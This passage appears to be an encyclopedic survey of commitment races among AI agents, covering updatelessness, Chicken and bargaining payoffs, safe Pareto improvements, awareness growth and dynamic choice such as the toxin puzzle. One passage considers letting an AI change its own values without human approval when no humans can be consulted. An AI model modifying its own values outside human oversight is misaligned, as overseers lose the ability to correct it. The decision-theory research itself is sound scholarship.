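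Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems may fail to foresee this and choose better commitments, because the incentive to commit early means they may be much less wise when they commit than they will be later. They would all benefit if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

Kokotajlo also considers why such disasters would be more likely among AI systems than among people, who seldom fight to mutual ruin. A program can permanently bind itself on a whim by altering its code, which people can't do. AI systems may also make credible threats more easily, be harder to retaliate against, and care less about their reputations. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he describes his claims as weakly held. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he says he is now glad he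 couldn't commit himself to it.

A commenter under the essay objected that either side can stop the race by refusing to look. If Bob wears a blindfold, Alice gains nothing by throwing out her steering wheel, and if both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is much like a commitment, because it binds Bob to act on his prior in the hope that Alice will notice and adapt. The blindfold also doesn't stop Alice from observing or predicting him.

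### Why updatelessness does not end the race

Martín Soto argues in a February 2024 essay that advanced AI systems are unlikely to avoid these conflicts simply by being updateless, although some people expect them to. An updateless agent still has to use its prior to decide how far its actions should depend on what it learns about others.

In Chicken, a driver might plan to watch his opponent and dare only if she yields. This plan avoids a crash with anyone who has already committed to daring. But an opponent who knows about the plan will commit to daring, even if she would otherwise have been too cautious, because she can be sure he will yield. If he were going to dare regardless, she might yield instead.

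Whether to commit first depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a driver can either commit to daring before looking, or wait. Let q be her prior probability that the other driver has already committed blindly. If she commits, she crashes into a committed opponent, while an uncommitted one sees her commitment and yields, so her expected payoff is −10q. If she waits, she yields to a committed opponent, and a coin toss decides who yields when the opponent is uncommitted, so her expected payoff is −q − 0.5(1 − q). Committing is better when q is below 1/19, or about 5%.

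| Alice's q | Bob's q | What they do | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | both commit | −10 | −10 |
| 3% | 20% | only Alice commits | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | 20% | both wait | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All of these drivers maximise expected value by their own priors. The two who crash each thought the other would probably be cautious. Each could have learned more by thinking longer about her opponent, but by her prior that looked like a bad idea, because she might have found that he had committed and then felt obliged to yield.

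The calculation assumes that the opponent's choice is independent of the driver's. Two identical EDT or FDT agents would realise that if one commits, the other does too, so they would both wait and toss the coin. Wei Dai raised a version of this point in a 2009 discussion, noting that agents of this kind can't always decide to think less than their opponents, because the opponents may decide the same. He thought this might offer a way out of the race, but that it would be very hard to use it to decide how long an AI should think. It also does little to help agents that reason differently from each other, or that have committed before finding out how alike they are.

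### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this picture of agents that are afraid to learn. He argued that if an updateless agent's earlier self would have wanted it to hold firm against a committed opponent, learning of the commitment won't make it yield. The agent never needs to stay ignorant unless somebody punishes it for knowing things, which would be against the punisher's own interests.

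Soto agreed that an updateless agent can safely look at anything, and said his description of it as scared was only a caricature. But the agent can still go wrong when it decides in advance which facts its actions will depend on. If it lets its choice in Chicken depend on what the opponent has done, opponents can exploit it, and if it doesn't, it may crash. As with the question of how long to reason, no rule for making this decision works for every prior, so updateless agents with different priors may adopt policies that clash. Yudkowsky's point therefore shows that the agent need not fear information, but it doesn't help the drivers in the first row of the table.

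Yudkowsky had also proposed, in a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, a way to respond to agents that commit to unfair demands. In his example, two people must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing. If he thinks $5 each is fair and the other person demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding $6, however early they commit to it. Under this rule, the second of the two AI systems above would accept a demand for 66.7 units just under three quarters of the time. The first would then average just under 50 units and the second just under 25, which is wasteful but much better than war.

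A commenter suggested something similar for Chicken. If Bob dares slightly more than 5% of the time against an opponent who has committed to daring, she averages slightly less than −0.5 and would rather have tossed the coin. But when Bob meets someone who has committed anyway, he averages roughly −1.45 instead of −1.

These policies deter only people who take them into account before committing. Derek Parfit described the same weakness in a 1984 thought experiment about two people on an island. One has become someone who always carries out his threats, and he forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow them both up. She can free herself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, provided he knows she has done so. One day he forgets this, threatens her over a coconut, and they both die.

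Soto also points out that an opponent with a different idea of fairness can use the same method and punish others in proportion to how far their idea of fairness departs from hers. Whether an agent does better by trying to shape her behaviour or by adapting to it then depends on which side is more likely to adjust, and the agent must again judge that from its prior.

Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents would not play in a way that rewards attempts to outmanoeuvre them. But he acknowledged a basic problem that he doesn't know how to solve, and said he had described properties a solution should have without deriving them from first principles. Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of particular games into a general decision theory.

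Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. As a system becomes more capable, it gets better at beating a human at Go but not at beating a copy of itself, because the copy improves at the same rate. More capable agents will find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to cheat. Soto thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences could easily coordinate on good outcomes without falling into commitment races. That figure is a personal judgement, and Soto grants that some patterns of reasoning may turn out to be reliably safe.

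### Commitments that depend on the other side's

An agent can avoid committing prematurely by making its commitment conditional. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2010 that each player could commit to cooperating if the other has made a matching commitment. Cooperation is then stable, because a player who withdraws her commitment also loses the other's cooperation. In Moshe Tennenholtz's "program equilibrium" (2004), the players submit programs that can read each other's source code and respond to it.

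When both sides make conditional commitments, those commitments may not determine the outcome, and *Conditional strategy equilibrium* lists circularity and multiplicity among the problems. If both drivers commit to daring exactly when the other yields, their commitments don't determine which of them dares. If one driver commits to copying the other, and the other commits to doing the opposite of the first, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments.

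These schemes also assume that each side can verify the other's commitment. Players have to disclose their strategies or their code, which may be impractical according to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*. According to *Conditional Recall*, the schemes have problems when nobody can fully inspect the code or when its owner can change it afterward.

Even with perfect verification, the agent has to choose the conditions of its commitment. A commenter under Kokotajlo's essay thought the agent could protect itself by adding an exception such as "unless I meet an agent with commitment X". Kokotajlo replied that it takes a long time to think of all the right exceptions. Meanwhile, the agent may realise that some opponent will threaten it no matter what it does, and make an exception for that opponent, which amounts to giving in.

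Another commenter proposed that the agent commit to a procedure in which it and any bargaining partner it meets combine their beliefs at that time into a shared picture of the world, then apply an agreed bargaining solution to it. This lets the agent keep learning about the world after committing. The agent still has to decide which bargaining solutions to accept, so the proposal doesn't prevent the clash between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky systems. Kokotajlo thought the proposal might be reasonable but wanted stronger evidence that it was safe, because other commitments that had seemed good to him had turned out to be dangerous.

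He has since suggested that an agent could also choose what it thinks about. It would keep studying bargaining in general but put off predicting what particular adversaries will do until it had found a strategy with good properties. This might avoid the choice between thinking too little and learning too much, if general reasoning about bargaining doesn't already reveal how the adversaries will behave. Soto warns that thinking about basic game-theoretic incentives can reveal this.

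### The boomerang protocol

A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum would give agents time to withdraw commitments that clash. It requires a shared registry, perhaps a blockchain or an international body, that records when each agent publishes a commitment. A commitment becomes binding only at its "freeze time", a fixed period after publication. Before then, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, which it reveals after the freeze time. The decision may depend on what happens to another commitment only if that commitment freezes earlier.

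Suppose the period is one minute. One second after the start, Alice publishes a commitment to dare. Bob publishes the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. They would crash without the protocol, but it gives them both most of a minute to notice the conflict. Bob's commitment freezes second, so he can decide to withdraw it unless Alice withdraws hers. Alice keeps hers and gets 0, while Bob yields and gets −1.

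The seal prevents a second race, in which Alice and Bob would each try to be the first to reveal that they were going to keep their commitment. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a sealed decision before the freeze time cancel the commitment, so telling an opponent early would be self-defeating.

Another rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a commitment Bob makes later, if he permits it. Bob might then offer to stop his car and pay her 0.2 if she stops too. If stopping itself has a payoff of 0, she gets 0.2 and he gets −0.2, which is better for both than 0 and −1. Both would have been too hurried at the start to think of this deal.

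Under the protocol, Bob might still dare in order to build a reputation for ruthlessness, but daring is less attractive because both drivers know who came first and only the second can make a safe conditional decision. A trusted intermediary could also undermine the protocol by submitting someone's decision after that person had announced it in public. According to the proposal, the biggest obstacle is adoption, since a commitment made elsewhere would bind immediately and the registry would have to be more credible or convenient than the alternatives.

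The protocol also relies on clock time. It suits agents that can all reach the same registry, but Kokotajlo's race includes agents that only predict each other. They may have settled their policies long before either could publish anything, and nothing can keep those policies provisional for a minute.

### Agreements that make conflict cheaper

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has.

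A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off than they would have been under their original strategies, whatever those strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair, and they can keep their original demands. For instance, they could agree that if bargaining fails, they will simulate a war and abide by the result. Suppose a real war would destroy 80 of 100 units and leave the rest to the winner, and each side is equally likely to win. Each side would then get 10 units on average from fighting. If they simulate the war instead and the winner takes all 100 units, each side gets 50 on average.

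But if conflict costs less, an agent may demand more. Someone who would have asked for 60 units when failure meant war might ask for 90 when it means a simulation, and the other side, anticipating this, may refuse to take part. DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might reassure it:

- participation independence: the agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part;
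- foreknowledge independence: the agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

An agent could ask for 60% whether or not the other side joins, even though it would have asked for only 50% if it had known from the start that the other side would stay out. This agent would meet the first condition but fail the second. It is an open question which of the two conditions agents would insist on.

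DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, each agent would prefer to join an arrangement that leaves nobody worse off than if they had given in completely. If both sides demand 60%, for example, each would be sure of at least 40%. The result assumes that the agents commit independently, that each can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances, and that no agent expects those who refuse the arrangement to bargain harder against those who accept it. Without such assumptions, the two sides might insist on different arrangements and face the original bargaining problem again.

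An AI can also give its successor a "surrogate goal", an extra goal that the successor values slightly more than its original one, so that opponents will threaten the surrogate goal instead of the original. According to DiGiovanni, this arguably works only if the AI does it before making any other bargaining commitments. An early AI that rushed into other commitments could therefore lose this option.

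Its developers could also remove the option by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a company that forbids its AI from changing its own values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war between AIs wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans.

Soto thinks a newly built AI would be in much the same position as people are now. It would see that a few commitments were clearly good and a few clearly bad, and would have to judge most of the rest without thinking about them for too long. If people saw it about to make a naive commitment, they could make sure it first learned about options such as safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists a brief first report on whether current models are willing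 to make commitments that unwisely rule out these options, and says very limited capacity is holding the work back.

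## Possibilities the agent had not conceived of at creation

An agent that hurries to commit before its opponents do may misjudge the probability of some possibilities and fail to think of others. For example, a driver in Chicken can allow for a 3% chance that her opponent has already committed, but she can't allow for a possibility she has never thought of, because she hasn't assigned it any probability, not even zero.

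Philosophers and economists call an agent's failure to conceive of a possibility unawareness, and they call coming to conceive of a new one awareness growth. Ordinary conditioning can't handle awareness growth. Suppose an agent has divided all its credence between X and Y and then thinks of a third possibility, Z. It was certain of "X or Y", and since conditioning never lowers a probability of 1, Z would have to stay at zero. The agent needs a new prior that covers all three.

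The agent can't plan in advance how to respond to possibilities it hasn't conceived of. It can list the possible results of a coin toss, but it can't list the specific ideas that might later occur to it, because it would already have to have them, as Pettigrew (2022) points out in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* A policy chosen at creation therefore covers only what the agent could conceive of then.

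### Keeping the old plan or revising it

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, describe two ways for an updateless agent to respond when its awareness grows:

- A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its current policy.
- An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at time 0 over everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those that fit what it has already done.

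Open-mindedness is different from updating. Suppose an agent that had no notion of Omega at its creation learns, at the same moment, that such beings exist and that Omega's coin landed tails. An open-minded agent adds Omega and the coin to its prior as possibilities, with heads and tails equally likely. So, unlike an updateful agent, it pays the $100, provided that its new prior doesn't give too much weight to beings who reward refusing.

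A closed-minded agent never goes back on a plan, but its plan may leave out something important or no longer make sense. For instance, a player might discover halfway through a board game that the rules forbid a move she was relying on. Macé and colleagues suggest that she could follow the nearest permitted policy, or be open-minded only in such cases.

### The predictor who always dares

Their main example is a game of Chicken in which Alice plays against a predictor and sees his move before making hers. The payoffs are the same as before, so Alice loses 1 if she yields to a predictor who dares and 10 if they crash.

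A normal predictor foresees Alice's whole policy and makes the best reply to it. He dares if she would yield on seeing him dare, and yields if she would dare whatever he did. Alice should therefore adopt the policy of always daring, which gets her 0, even though she would be better off yielding if he dared.

A "crazy" predictor dares no matter what he foresees. He need not be irrational, since he might like crashing, or he might have committed himself to some principle of fairness that Alice has never heard of. If Alice knows that both types exist and gives the crazy type a prior probability of p, her two main policies are worth

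- always dare: (1 − p) × 0 + p × (−10) = −10p
- yield if the predictor dares: −1

Under the second policy both types dare, so she gets −1 from either. She should yield to daring once p exceeds 1/10.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of the crazy type. As far as she can tell, always daring is certain to get her 0, so she adopts that policy at time 0. Then she sees the predictor dare, which makes her think of the crazy type for the first time.

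If Alice is closed-minded, she drives on, and if the predictor is crazy, they crash. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given the crazy type at time 0. If that probability is 1/2, always daring had an expected value of −5, so she yields.

If the answer is 5%, always daring was worth −0.5, so she drives on, even though she can work out that a crash is coming. A normal predictor would have foreseen her daring and yielded, but this one dared. An updateful agent would yield whatever the value of p, because at this point yielding gives −1 and daring gives −10. So an open-minded agent still accepts losses in one possible world for the sake of gains in another, but it includes more worlds in the calculation.

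### Exploiting an open mind

A normal predictor can exploit this. When he foresees Alice's policy, he also foresees what she will do after she thinks of the crazy type. If her revised p will be above 1/10, he knows that his daring will make her think of the crazy type and that she will then yield. He therefore dares, and Alice gets −1 from him, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0.

| Alice | Against the normal predictor | Against the crazy predictor | Average if p is 1/2 |
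|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some adversary does best by making it aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that adversary than it would have done under its old policy. They define two versions of open-mindedness:

- Ex ante optimal: whenever its awareness grows, the agent revises its prior and switches to the available policy that is best by the revised prior.
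- Unexploitable: the agent does the same unless switching would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to policies that were acceptable before its awareness grew.

No agent can always be both unexploitable and ex ante optimal. In Alice's game, the only unexploitable policy is to always dare, which gets −5 when p is 1/2, while the ex ante optimal policy gets −1. The same conflict can arise whenever an adversary can reveal something that changes the agent's mind in the adversary's favour, if the change hurts the agent in the worlds where the adversary reveals it but helps the agent on average over all worlds.

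Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version and think the unexploitable version gives too much importance to avoiding exploitation. The payoffs support this preference. Compared with yielding, always daring gains Alice 1 against a normal predictor and loses her 9 against a crazy one, so it is worthwhile only if 1 − p > 9p, which means p < 1/10. The ex ante optimal policy already dares in that case, so the two versions differ only when always daring loses more than it gains in expectation. An Alice who had known about both types from the start, with the same p, would then also have yielded and accepted the −1.

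One commenter objected that open-mindedness does not solve the problem of commitment races, because opponents can still rush to make outlandish commitments, expecting an open-minded agent to revise its prior and give way when it learns of them. The reply was that opponents can gain only by revealing things the agent would have wanted to consider from the beginning.

This reply depends on how Alice arrives at p. Suppose p should be 5%, but seeing a predictor dare makes such an impression on her that she settles on 20% and yields. Every normal predictor will then dare, and she will get −1 instead of the −0.5 she could expect from always daring. She also has to allow for the effect of her policy on p. If 20% of opponents would commit to daring when they know she yields, but only 5% when they know she always dares, then always daring is worth −0.5 rather than −2, and she should do it.

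### A prior for the new possibility

Macé and colleagues don't say what p should be. They would like the agent to have principles that assign a prior to any set of possibilities, so that it can reapply them whenever the set grows. As a deliberately unrealistic example, they use the principle of indifference, which gives each hypothesis the same probability and so makes p 1/2. But if Alice distinguished ten kinds of normal predictor, the same principle would give the crazy type a probability of 1/11, and she would dare. More realistically, she might consider how often the evolutionary processes that could have shaped her opponents would produce the crazy type.

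The best-known rule for extending a prior comes from economics. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model a decision maker whose preferences among bets on the old possibilities do not change when she discovers new ones. They show that her credences in the old possibilities must then keep the same ratios to one another. (The name refers to ordinary conditioning, which also preserves ratios but removes possibilities instead of adding them.)

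The philosopher Richard Bradley has a similar rule, which Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates with the weather. Someone has a credence of 0.4 that tomorrow will be rainy and cold and 0.1 that it will be snowy and cold, with the rest spread over other kinds of weather. Then she realises that it might be misty instead. If she gives mist 0.2, she has to scale her other credences down by a fifth, so rainy and cold falls to 0.32 and snowy and cold to 0.08, which keeps the first four times as likely as the second.

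However, the rule doesn't require her to give mist a probability of 0.2. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of a new event, and note that standard Bayesian theory does not specify a starting prior either. That is a fair defence, but it does not help Alice. She began with a single hypothesis, the normal predictor, so there are no ratios to preserve, and the rule allows any value of p.

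### Counterexamples to fixed ratios

The rule can also give the wrong answer about the old possibilities. In an example from Mahtani, a guest in a shared flat hears someone singing in the shower. As far as she knows, only the landlord and one tenant, Bob, live there, so she gives each of them a credence of 1/2. Her credence that the singer is a tenant is therefore also 1/2. Then she realises that there might be a second tenant. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" were equally likely before, so if she preserves their ratio, they must be equally likely now, which leaves a probability of zero that the second tenant is singing.

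A natural repair preserves the ratio only between possibilities that are both incompatible with the new one. This lets the guest keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and give each of the three people 1/3, which raises the probability that the singer is a tenant to 2/3. But the repair fails in Mahtani's second example, which has the same formal structure. Someone about to see a fair coin tossed thinks that the tails side always shows a lion, and then learns that some coins show Stonehenge there. The repaired rule would keep heads and the lion equally likely, because both are incompatible with Stonehenge, so any credence she gave to Stonehenge would push heads below 1/2. She should instead keep heads at 1/2 and divide the other half between the two designs. Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results, and that we have to look at the attitudes an agent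 is disposed to have towards propositions it has not yet thought of.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, object that becoming aware of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work, and he concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him. He had not thought of this, and becoming aware of it makes an affair less likely relative to the two simply being good friends.

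The ratios between the probabilities of old possibilities can also change when an agent only divides those possibilities more finely. Someone wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that its language might be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is a simple man who would choose an easy film, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that keeping the ratios fixed is appropriate when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones, but that rationality does not always require it.

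Some philosophers have tried to save part of the traditional approach. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides awareness growth into two stages, a change in what the agent can conceive of and then an extension of its beliefs. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that standard Bayesian theory needs no amendment, because awareness growth is an increase in the agent's ability to tell possibilities apart.

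### How little the usual arguments settle

Pettigrew looks for a better rule by taking six arguments for conditioning on evidence and asking what they imply when awareness grows instead. Some of them compare plans for changing credences by the expected usefulness or accuracy of the resulting credences. An agent can't calculate these expectations for new ideas, because its present credences don't cover the ways its awareness might grow. These arguments therefore put no limit on what it may believe afterwards.

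Others show that an agent can lose money for certain unless its present credences are an average of those it might adopt later. This requirement rules out very little, because someone who is 50% sure that her friend Jan is on the left may still jump to 90% after thinking of one new distinction, as long as she would have dropped to 10% after thinking of another.

The remaining arguments require an agent to keep its old credences whenever it divides a possibility into finer ones. Pettigrew finds this too strict. Suppose an agent knows nothing about Jan's politics and gives 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. The agent then learns that there are two distinct kinds of liberal. It might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, because it would have started that way if it had known about all four. This raises its credence that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2.

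According to Pettigrew, even the strict arguments apply only while the agent still accepts its old credences as its own view of the world. A new possibility can lead the agent to stop accepting them because it sees that it set them without the full picture. This typically happens when the agent realises that it would have started with a different prior had it thought of the possibility then. Usually only some of its credences are affected. For example, thinking of a new political position may unsettle someone's beliefs about Jan but not their beliefs about how many white rhinos are left.

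This is close to what an open-minded agent does when it asks what prior it should have had at time 0. But Pettigrew thinks no norm determines when an agent should abandon its old credences, and that more than one set of new credences may be rational.

A betting argument he discusses gives Alice a reason to make p greater than zero. If she remained certain that the predictor was normal after thinking of the crazy type, she would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if he is normal. She could not gain from this ticket and might lose her dollar. But the argument gives her no reason to choose 50% rather than 5%, and her choice matters because she yields at 50%, while at 5% she drives on and risks a crash. Two open-minded agents can therefore start with the same policy, think of the same new possibility and do opposite things, without either being irrational.

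### When an open-minded agent would close its mind

Nothing guarantees that an open-minded agent will stay open-minded. It might decide at some point to bind itself to the policy it has. Macé and colleagues think it would want to do this only if at least one of three things were true:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent expects that staying open-minded could give it beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse.
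- Others respond differently to open-minded and closed-minded agents, even when everything else is equal.

The last of these matters most in a commitment race, because a fixed policy may be easier for others to simulate. Suppose Alice now knows about the crazy type and gives it 5%, so she wants to keep daring. A tenth of the normal predictors can't follow her open-minded reasoning and wrongly expect her to yield, so they dare too. Her chance of meeting someone who dares regardless of her policy is then 5% + 9.5% = 14.5%. Always daring is worth −1.45, so her best option is to yield, which is worth −1. If she visibly closed her mind, all the normal predictors would read her correctly, and always daring would be worth −0.5. Closing her mind gains her 0.5, but she can't change course if she later thinks of something else.

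To decide whether the gain is worth it, she has to put a value on discoveries she can't yet describe. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) propose extending the reflection principle from probabilities to values. In their example, someone wondering whether to become a parent should defer to the valuations of a future self who is exactly like her except more aware. If she doesn't know what those valuations will be, she can average over the possibilities.

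Alice could use this principle before the crazy type occurs to her. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to "something I haven't thought of". She guesses that if she knew what it was, she would be equally likely to value always daring at −10 or at 0, an average of −5. Always daring is then worth 0.3 × (−5) = −1.5 overall. If yielding never loses her more than 1, she should yield to daring, and she has no reason to bind herself to anything else.

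Steele and Stefánsson have doubts about such catch-all hypotheses, because it is unclear how an agent could define "everything else" without some grasp of what it includes. An agent with a catch-all also still has to choose between an open and a closed mind. If Alice had given the catch-all only 10%, always daring would have been worth −0.5 and she would have adopted that policy. When she later thought of the crazy type, she would still have to decide whether to replace her rough guess with a considered value of p.

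The principle applies only if nothing about the future self has changed for the worse. An agent that expects someone to manipulate its judgement while showing it new possibilities has no reason to defer to the resulting self, and may prefer to stop considering new possibilities before that happens.

But an agent with no catch-all sees no such disadvantage in ignoring later discoveries. Before Alice thinks of the crazy type, her prior implies that always daring is certain to get her 0 and that no discovery could make another policy better. Even a slight advantage in being easy to predict would then persuade her to bind herself to always daring.

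## Whether a policy chosen at creation binds the later agent

Alice can bind herself to always daring by throwing out her steering wheel, or she can simply resolve to drive on. Without a wheel, she cannot swerve when the predictor dares, so she has no decision left to make. If she has only made a resolution, she can still swerve, and she must decide whether her earlier resolution gives her a reason not to. Even if she has done neither, she would have bound herself if she had considered the matter at time 0, and for an updateless agent that is reason enough to drive on.

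Most agents that meet Omega first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so the case for paying has to rest on a commitment they never made. Philosophers have mostly discussed resolutions that people did make, as part of the study of dynamic choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* defines a dynamic choice problem as one in which a series of choices serves a person badly even though each choice seems to serve her well.

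### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka published the standard example in 1983. A billionaire offers a woman $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and if she passes, she will receive the money hours before she is due to drink. She can keep it even if she never drinks. *Just Imagine* (2023) specifies that she may not make bets, do anything that would make her irrational, or arrange to avoid the toxin's effects. She can therefore rely only on her own resolve.

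Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, lays out Kavka's argument that an agent offered money for intending tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon cannot win it. By tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will make no difference to that. She knows tonight that she will then have no good reason to drink and a substantial reason not to. Nobody can intend to do something she believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason to avoid, so the agent cannot form the intention to drink.

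Whether she wins depends on how she makes choices that are spread out over time. There are three main ways:

- Naive choice: she adopts the plan that looks best now, without asking whether she will want to carry it out later.
- Sophisticated choice: she predicts what she will want later, and considers only plans that she expects to carry out.
- Resolute choice: she adopts the best plan and then carries it out, even if she would by then prefer not to, provided that things have turned out as she expected.

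Suppose she would pay $10,000 to avoid the day of illness. To get the money, a naive chooser would form the intention to drink, then refuse and keep the full $1,000,000. This works only if she can avoid thinking about tomorrow, and Levy reads Kavka as arguing that she cannot. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she will refuse, so she forms no intention and gets nothing. A resolute chooser intends to drink, does so, and is $990,000 better off.

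A resolute chooser would still do better if the billionaire read minds less accurately. Wapner (2024) considers a version with a lie detector and puts the accuracy of current detectors at 70% to 80%. If the detector is right 75% of the time, a sophisticated chooser who falsely claims that she intends to drink will pass a quarter of the time, for an average of $250,000. A resolute chooser who tells the truth, and drinks whether or not she passes, averages $740,000. She does better than the liar whenever the detector is right more than 50.5% of the time.

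In Parfit's hitchhiker, CDT and EDT agents are sophisticated choosers and cannot honestly promise to pay the driver who finds them in the desert. Resolute agents can, so they get the ride. This shows that being resolute is beneficial, but it leaves open whether the woman in the toxin puzzle, who is offered money for intending to drink a toxin, has any reason to drink it once the money is in the bank.

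### Whether a good plan justifies the act

The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen held that it can be rational to carry out a plan because it was rational to adopt it. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) calls McClennen's 1990 book on dynamic choice groundbreaking. According to Levy, McClennen treats the toxin puzzle as a problem of coordination within one person.

Gauthier compares whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking is worth $990,000, while not intending and not drinking is worth nothing. To follow the better course, the woman has to believe she will drink, and she can believe this only if she thinks drinking is in her interest. Gauthier argues that this belief is part of her best plan, so she should not drop it when the money arrives.

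One objection is that she could do better by intending tonight to drink and then changing her mind tomorrow. Gauthier replies that nobody can adopt this plan, because someone who plans to change her mind does not really intend to drink. Another objection is that, even if drinking belongs to the best plan, refusing is better than drinking when she compares only those two acts. Gauthier replies that she should judge acts as parts of plans, because people who follow the best plans do better in the long run than people who look for the best act each time.

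Levy disagrees with Gauthier. Gauthier judges the plan by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative plan, so by the same standard the woman should judge drinking by comparing its outcome with that of refusing. People who stick to good plans do better overall, but this shows only that it is good to be such a person. Some of that person's acts may still be irrational. Believing Gauthier's view would earn the woman a million dollars, but a profitable belief can still be false. Levy concludes that a rational plan can contain an irrational act.

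Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion by considering threats. Gauthier at first assumed that if someone acquired a disposition because she reasonably believed it would make her life go better, it is rational for her to act on it. Parfit (2001) points out that when other people can see what we are like, we might benefit from becoming disposed to fulfil our threats. In Parfit's island example, a man has good reason to become someone who always carries out his threats. By Gauthier's assumption, it is then rational for him to blow up himself and his companion over a coconut. Parfit thinks it was rational for the man to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it.

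Gauthier later narrowed his claim. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier's 1984 theory was meant to make it rational to carry out both assurances and threats, and his 1994 theory only assurances. The difference comes from a test for reconsidering a plan. As Levy describes it, the woman should abandon her plan only if carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never adopted it. If she drinks, she still has $990,000 more than she would have had without the plan, so she should drink. The man whose threat has failed would die if he carried it out, but would have lived if he had never made it, so he should back down.

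MacIntosh argues that both versions fail because they approve the same acts as the ordinary theory, under which people should neither keep assurances nor carry out threats. In MacIntosh's view, a consistent theory that met Gauthier's aims would have to approve of doing both, and could do so only if the agent first changed her aims so that carrying out the intention served them. The woman would have to make herself want to drink the toxin. That is closer to self-modification than to resolve, because by tomorrow afternoon she would no longer be acting against her preferences.

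### What the ability to bind oneself shows

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004) defend ordinary decision theory differently, by blaming its bad results on the agent's inability to bind herself. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) examines this defence, beginning with their case of Satan's apple.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. A piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so she gains by taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. She takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after 100 pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and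 stay in Eden.

Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that Eve's theory is fine and that she merely lacks the useful ability to bind herself. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

"Binding" could mean having extra options that each lead directly to the outcome of some strategy, or it could mean having the willpower to carry out any plan. Meacham shows that only the extra options help someone who follows ordinary decision theory. If she uses her willpower to carry out a plan that the theory approves at every step, she ends up where she would have been anyway. If she carries out any other plan, she is no longer following the theory. Resolute choice is therefore a rival to ordinary decision theory rather than an addition to it.

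The principle would also affect the argument that EDT agents must be doing something right because they get rich in Newcomb's problem. Arntzenius describes a case in which they get poor. Someone can bet on each of ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win it.

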